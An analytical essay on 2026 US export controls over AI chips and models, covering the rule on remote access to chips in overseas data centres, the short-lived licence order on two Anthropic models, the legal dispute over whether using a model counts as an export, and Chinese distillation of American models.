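"Knowledge" has its usual legal meaning, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the notice that introduced the rule, also requires data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them. This duty is heavier than usual, because exporters who see no red flag can normally accept what a customer tells them.

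The new rule also applies whether or not the exporter knows that a tenant's models will serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. BIS's policy statement of May 2025 applied only when the exporter knew this, which few sellers could. The new test depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets.

The licence requirement continues after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys chips to serve a local bank, and a year later wants to rent them to a developer in Hangzhou. US rules count a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, so the data centre would need a licence first. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export. The owner also cannot rely on the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign-made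 equipment with a small share of American content.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that must keep buying new chips to stay in business.

The rule still lets Chinese companies rent chips for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show each user, because BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. This exception is harder to enforce than the rest of the rule because someone has to know which program is running, and the same chips can train a recommender one month and a language model the next.

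### How many chips reach the threshold

A volume of computing power is significant if its total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. TPP is a score (operations times bits) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses to decide which chips need a licence. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result, under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A data centre's TPP is the sum of its chips' scores.

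These results come from Nvidia's published figures for two of its chips. They exclude sparsity, a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the speeds in some of Nvidia's advertising, because the regulation does not count it.

| | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second, in trillions | 989.5 | 2,250 |
| Score per chip (operations × 16) | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | 758 | 334 |
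| Servers needed, at eight chips each | 95 | 42 |

At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, 758 H200s would draw about one megawatt, roughly a hundredth of the power that the servers in the alleged Thai smuggling case would have needed. A university group renting 50 chips is far below the threshold, and a developer training a leading model on tens of thousands of chips is far above it.

A tenant just below the threshold could still train a model that was among the best available two years ago, though not one that would lead today. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which matches the H200 in arithmetic speed. With 758 chips, the same training would take about 3,680 hours, or five months.

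A fixed score also covers smaller rentals as chips improve. Moving from the H200 to the B200 cuts the number of chips allowed by more than half. The effect of the old limits on encryption keys changed in the opposite way, since a 40-bit key protected the user less every year. In either case, officials have to keep revising the number to keep its effect the same.

A tenant could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work between sites. Two sites with 400 H200s each would score about 6.3 million separately and 12.7 million together. The rule adds their scores together if the sites are "linked data centres", meaning that they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. If the tenant rented from two unrelated companies, the sites would probably not be linked, and neither company would see the total. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider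 separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and expect how scores are added up to be a main subject of industry comments.

### Licences for five more countries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

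This licence requirement may do more to prevent smuggling than the section on remote access does. The Bangkok company in the alleged Super Micro scheme could place its order without a licensing officer looking at it. Now an officer would see the application before the servers left and could ask how the company planned to power them.

BIS's stated reason is that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Known cases support this for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The reason for including Brazil is much less obvious, because the best-documented smuggling routes run through South-East Asia.

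### What a provider can know about a tenant

A data-centre company has a continuing relationship with its tenant and controls the machines, so it can learn things that a chip exporter can't. How much the evidence is worth varies:

| Evidence | What the provider can find out | How a tenant can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Registered owners, headquarters and parent company | Rent through a firm with local owners |
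| Payment | Which company and bank pay, and who guarantees the bill | Have a partner pay |
| Scale | Exactly how many chips the tenant has, and for how long | Split the work among unrelated providers |
| Pattern of use | Electricity demand, network traffic and hours of activity | Mix different kinds of work |
| Contents | Usually very little | Encrypt data or describe the project falsely |

Scale is the most reliable of these, since the provider has to count chips to send a bill. Ownership is fairly easy to check if a company is honest, but hard if it was set up to deceive. Payment information can help in the second case. For example, a list of shareholders would not have revealed Megaspeed's reported loan from Alibaba.

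The pattern of chip use can distinguish some broad kinds of work. Training a large model usually keeps many closely connected chips busy for days or weeks, while a service that answers the public's questions is busier by day than at night. But training a recommendation system can look much like training a language model, and the pattern of use doesn't show whether the result is for an online shop or an army.

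To find out what a tenant is using its computers for, a provider would have to read the tenant's code and data. Most contracts give it no right to do so, and banks and hospitals would probably not rent from a provider that did. Even reading everything might not reveal the eventual use, because a general language model can draft advertisements or help plan an attack, and its developer may not know who will use it. The rule mostly avoids this difficulty by relying on headquarters and scale. In 2000 the United States similarly stopped asking what most foreign buyers would do with encryption and asked mainly whether they were governments.

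The two tests cover many harmless customers and miss some dangerous ones. A provider needs a licence to let a Chinese company use 1,000 chips to forecast the weather. A company owned outside China could train a model for the Chinese army without triggering section 744.24, unless the provider knew that a Chinese company was getting the computing power indirectly.

Some providers already have to check their customers. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for selling H200s to China. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, these include know-your-customer checks and lists of remote users. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the lawyer Wise (2026) tells cloud companies to expect to verify customers and document individual transactions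 if the bill becomes law.

### The comparison with DNA orders

Gene-synthesis companies also have to decide whether to serve a customer they may never have met. They check employers, addresses and sanctions lists much as a computing provider would, and both lose revenue when they refuse a customer. Neither industry has a shared record of refusals, so a rejected customer can try another supplier.

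A gene-synthesis company receives the sequence it is going to make, so it can compare the order with known pathogens and save its most demanding questions for the few orders that match. A computing provider has no comparable list of dangerous programs and usually can't see the program. It can use the number of chips to decide whom to question, but that indicates only how capable the result might be. DNA companies can also ask a biosafety officer to confirm that a project is genuine, whereas few AI developers have an equivalent independent officer whose signature a provider would recognise.

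A computing provider has more control after the sale than a DNA provider, which cannot recall DNA once it has shipped. The computing provider can watch a suspicious tenant for weeks and cut it off before the training run ends. Researchers have tested DNA providers with invented customers, and BIS could test data centres the same way by finding out how many would rent 800 chips to an invented Singaporean company with a parent in Shenzhen.

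### Objections and BIS's reasons

Critics question the rule's legal basis. The House voted twice to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the power to control remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", because sending the same chips directly to a Chinese company already requires a licence. That argument is stronger for new exports, where a chip crosses a border, than for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully years ago and has only changed tenants. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about the legal status of past arrangements as "significant but contestable".

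By the same reasoning, section 744.24 does not appear to apply when a Chinese company rents chips in a US data centre, because the rental involves no export and no transfer within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such rentals, which is one reason its supporters may still want it.

The way the government made the rule also drew criticism. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it without prior notice or public comment, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow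 at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Being written outside BIS does not make the rule unlawful, but BIS has to enforce it and answer exporters' questions about it.

Singapore objected to what its place on the list implied. Its government called the country a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Her request has some merit, because a Singaporean bank now needs a licence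 for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. Smugglers can register a company in a sixth country faster than Washington is likely to add that country to the list.

Malaysia has more investment at stake. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country told its data centres to comply, that the sector has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, and that analysts warn of slower growth. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. The effect depends largely on how many of those centres were built for Chinese tenants and how quickly BIS handles applications from the others. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that restrictions on remote access would probably also limit AI development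 in the United States.

Enforcement may be the hardest part. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May that the success of cloud controls would depend on their scope and on how well the government could enforce them. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre in Johor, but to learn who is using them they need rental contracts, payment records and computer logs. BIS has few officers abroad and already struggles to follow up ordinary visits.

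BIS relies on others for much of this work. Data centres must investigate their tenants, and in its notice BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the US export control system. Those threats give Malaysia and Singapore a reason to inspect data centres themselves, using legal powers that American officers lack there. They could also lead a government to report fewer problems, because each one is evidence that companies evaded the rule under its supervision.

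## The June 2026 licence order for two Anthropic models

The November 2026 rule on data centres restricts chips and doesn't apply to finished AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control models directly by ordering Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later and never said publicly which foreign users it was worried about.

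### The control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

The United States already had an export control on AI models, but nobody enforced it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added category 4E091 to the control list, for the unpublished weights of models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Running at 40 per cent of their full 16-bit speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips would take about 290 days to perform that many, so the category covered only the largest developers.

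Like a limit on key length, the threshold was easy to apply, because a developer could work out the number of operations from its own records. But it measured the computation used to train a model, not what the model could do. A developer with better training methods could stay under the threshold and still produce a model as capable as one above it.

The control also covered only the weights. Under the deemed-export rule, a company would have needed a licence even to give a copy of them to a foreign engineer in California. But it could have let a customer in Brazil send the model questions over the internet without a licence, because the weights would have stayed on the company's own computers.

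Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, gave its enforcement officials this instruction. The category stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the data-centre rule removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The category therefore still existed when the Commerce Department wanted to restrict a model in June 2026, but the department had promised not to use it, and it would not have covered ordinary customers anyway.

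### From the first letter to the lifting of controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. It opened Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners to use in defending computer systems. Officials came to believe that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking.

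On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Its main requirement was a licence before any export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg report). The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore also applied to Anthropic's own employees who were foreign persons. It was the first known US export control on particular AI models.

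The order took effect at once, and Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Asking for a passport at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build such models into their own software, which sends requests automatically. A Canadian programmer may be using an American company's account, and Anthropic would see only the company.

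The rule was meant for foreigners, but it took a better product away from Americans because the seller could not separate the two groups, as happened with Netscape's browser in the 1990s.

Access returned in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
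| 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

The 26 June exemption came in a second letter, which also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

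Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. It had a short list of known customers, most of which run or defend important infrastructure, and officials could consider them one by one, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. His letter records three commitments by Anthropic, listed in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promises officials early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government tests.

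Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, objects that the letter sets no criteria for bringing it back and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The conditions concerned the seller's future conduct more than the buyer's, as they did in the 1996 rule on 56-bit encryption.

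### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or be put to a military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

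The power over emerging technology suits a new AI model fairly well and does not depend on who the buyer is. Its weak point is the word "technology", which in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not identify any such item.

The military-intelligence ground does depend on the buyer, but it fits the order badly because the regulation concerns particular countries and the order covered every foreigner. The government could reply that a user in China can easily work through an account registered in Canada. That is a fair reason to look closely at foreign accounts in general, but a poor one for requiring a licence for a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own offices. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but still consider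 a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds also assume that letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the use of export law plausible on its face, but points out that it matters a great deal what exactly the government is controlling:

| What the government controls | Whom it affects | How well export law fits |
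|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle the file | Well, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed for a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of online software |

Lutnick's order was of the broadest kind. For foreigners inside the United States, the question is whether the company has "released" technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it has not, because users see answers but never the weights or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that being able to access a technology is not a release if nothing reveals the technology. Its earlier advice that remote use of software is not an export also supports this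 view, as does the House's passage of a bill that would give BIS power over remote access.

The essay also suggests that the models might qualify for the exemption for published software. That argument looks weaker, because the public can obtain and pass on published software, and Anthropic's customers never had a copy of the models.

The government would have had a better case if it had controlled dangerous answers. When a model writes an attack program for a foreign intelligence officer, that program may well be a controlled export. But most users want help with spreadsheets or essays, and the order covered them too.

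### What officials had assessed

Asked about the order at a House hearing in July, Kessler said the government had acted on its own assessment of the dangers of letting the model spread (S&P Global, 2026). He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes such assessments. By his account, officials had judged what the model could do and how widely it was available. Neither the published letter nor Kessler's testimony identifies a foreign user who had misused the model or a military-intelligence purpose it would serve.

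Officials could hardly have assessed each user, since Anthropic put the number of users in the hundreds of millions and BIS completes fewer than 2,000 end-use checks a year. But if the department feared particular intelligence services or the companies that work for them, it could also have added them to the Entity List. It had added nobody to that list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures that S&P Global cites. The 26 June list of approved organisations is the only sign that officials considered who would use either model, and the department has not published its reasons for choosing those organisations.

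Other departments did not review the order. Kessler said an is-informed letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A second department with the power to object might have stopped some of the sales to Iraq in the 1980s. In June, such a department might also have asked why the ban had to cover Canadians when the risk involved China and Russia.

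### The government's case and Anthropic's objections

Rozenshtein summarises the fullest account of the government's reasons, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the problem, and the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. When Anthropic refused, he said, the government used export controls as a last resort.

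Speed is the best argument for acting by letter. A new regulation can take months, and millions of people were already using Fable 5. The government obtained stronger safeguards and a promise of early access to future models within 18 days, whereas the new policy on synthetic DNA took 18 months to write.

Anthropic disputed both the facts and the procedure in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the night of the order. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked for the controls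 to be lifted, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

The order also raised a suspicion of favouritism. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. This does not prove a political motive, but a general rule that applied the same test to every developer would have addressed the suspicion in a way that a letter to one company could not. Mayer Brown suggest that BIS take a middle course by publishing technical criteria for models of concern in an existing temporary category of the control list.

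The licence order will probably influence other developers even though it has ended. Ten days before the licence order, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the executive order rules out mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the scheme. On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model first to a small group of customers whose names it had given to the government.

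### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 24 June 2026). It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

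The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never decided whether using a model is an export. The encryption cases and the Dutch dispute over bird flu research also left the main question without a lasting answer, because in each the government gave way or granted the licence before a higher court could decide it. A short emergency order is especially hard to test in court because it may end before a judge can rule.

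### How far the comparison with encryption holds

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, as with an encryption program. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over six hours. Once such a file is public, a government cannot recall it, just as it cannot recall published encryption source code.

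An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so running the copy would take at least 20 of them just to hold Kimi K3 at that size. By contrast, anybody with an ordinary computer could use strong encryption in the 1990s. A government that has lost control of a model's weights can still limit how much work people do with them by controlling chips.

Customers never received a copy of Fable 5. They sent requests to computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, and Anthropic could switch the model off within hours. The US government could not switch off encryption software that had already been exported. When it dropped its limits on key length, weak export versions remained in use around the world, and some were still causing security problems 15 years later.

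A company that hosts a model can also see what its customers ask for. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and uses smaller AI programs to block requests that look dangerous. No other seller in an export-control case has had such direct evidence of use. Gene-synthesis companies, for example, see the sequence a customer orders but not what the customer does with it. The June order was nonetheless based on nationality, which Anthropic could not check, even though the company could observe at least some of how customers used its models.

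Monitoring also has drawbacks. Anthropic concedes that the safeguard it added in June blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also still has to infer a user's purpose, because a request to find flaws in a program may come from the program's owner or from a thief.

### Foreign models

In the 1990s, software companies argued that export controls on encryption were pointless because foreigners could get it elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar argument about the results that had alarmed the government. It tested several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. The United States cannot withdraw Kimi K2.7, which is Chinese, so the order did not stop foreigners from getting those particular results.

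Closed models do have an advantage in harder work. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a test of Kimi K3's hacking ability that British and American government institutes published in July:

| Task | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gained full control of the target software, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
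| Completed the whole network attack, in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculates that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If those figures hold, foreign hackers who were denied a closed model could download a comparable one about half a year later.

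Such a delay could be worthwhile if defenders used the time to repair their systems. But foreign availability is in one way a stronger objection now than it was in 1996. American intelligence agencies then worried about ordinary people, who rarely looked for separate foreign encryption programs. The June order targeted skilled attackers, who are the people most able to find and run an open-weight model.

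The order may also have made foreign models more attractive. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They recommend that such countries keep open-weight models as a backup, but add that this carries its own political risks.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model gains some of the strong model's ability, even though the strong model's weights never leave its owner's computers. If the owner then closes the developer's account, the developer still has the saved answers and any model trained on them.

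The individual questions can look ordinary, since a developer that wants a model to be good at mathematics will ask mathematics questions. If a company needs a million answers and divides the work among 1,000 accounts over 30 days, each account sends about 33 questions a day, no more than a busy student might. The evidence is the pattern across accounts, such as shared payment details or questions that follow the same template.

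On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

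The Chinese officials are right that distillation is common, and it is not illegal in itself. But Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so a customer that does this may be breaking its contract. It is less certain how much the accused companies gained from distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

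Distillation gives the government its best argument that using a model is an export. If a rival can reproduce much of a model's ability by training on enough of its answers, letting that rival use the model freely is partly a transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay anticipates this argument and compares distillation with working out a program's source code from its object code. That is also possible, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is a sound reading of the regulations but a less convincing description of the risk, because recovering source code is slow and difficult, whereas the agencies claim that Chinese companies already distil American models on a large scale.

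It also complicates the argument from foreign availability. Foreign programmers in the 1990s could write their own encryption without American products, but the agencies allege that Moonshot's models got part of their ability from American ones. If so, the gap of a few months is partly due to how freely Chinese developers could use American models, and better control of access might widen it.

A nationality rule would be a poor way to get that control, because a company willing to open 1,000 accounts can pay Americans to open them. The developers that host the models are better placed to notice this, since they can compare questions and payments across accounts. But each developer sees only its own customers, so a company that splits its questions among several American models would be harder to detect unless the developers shared information.
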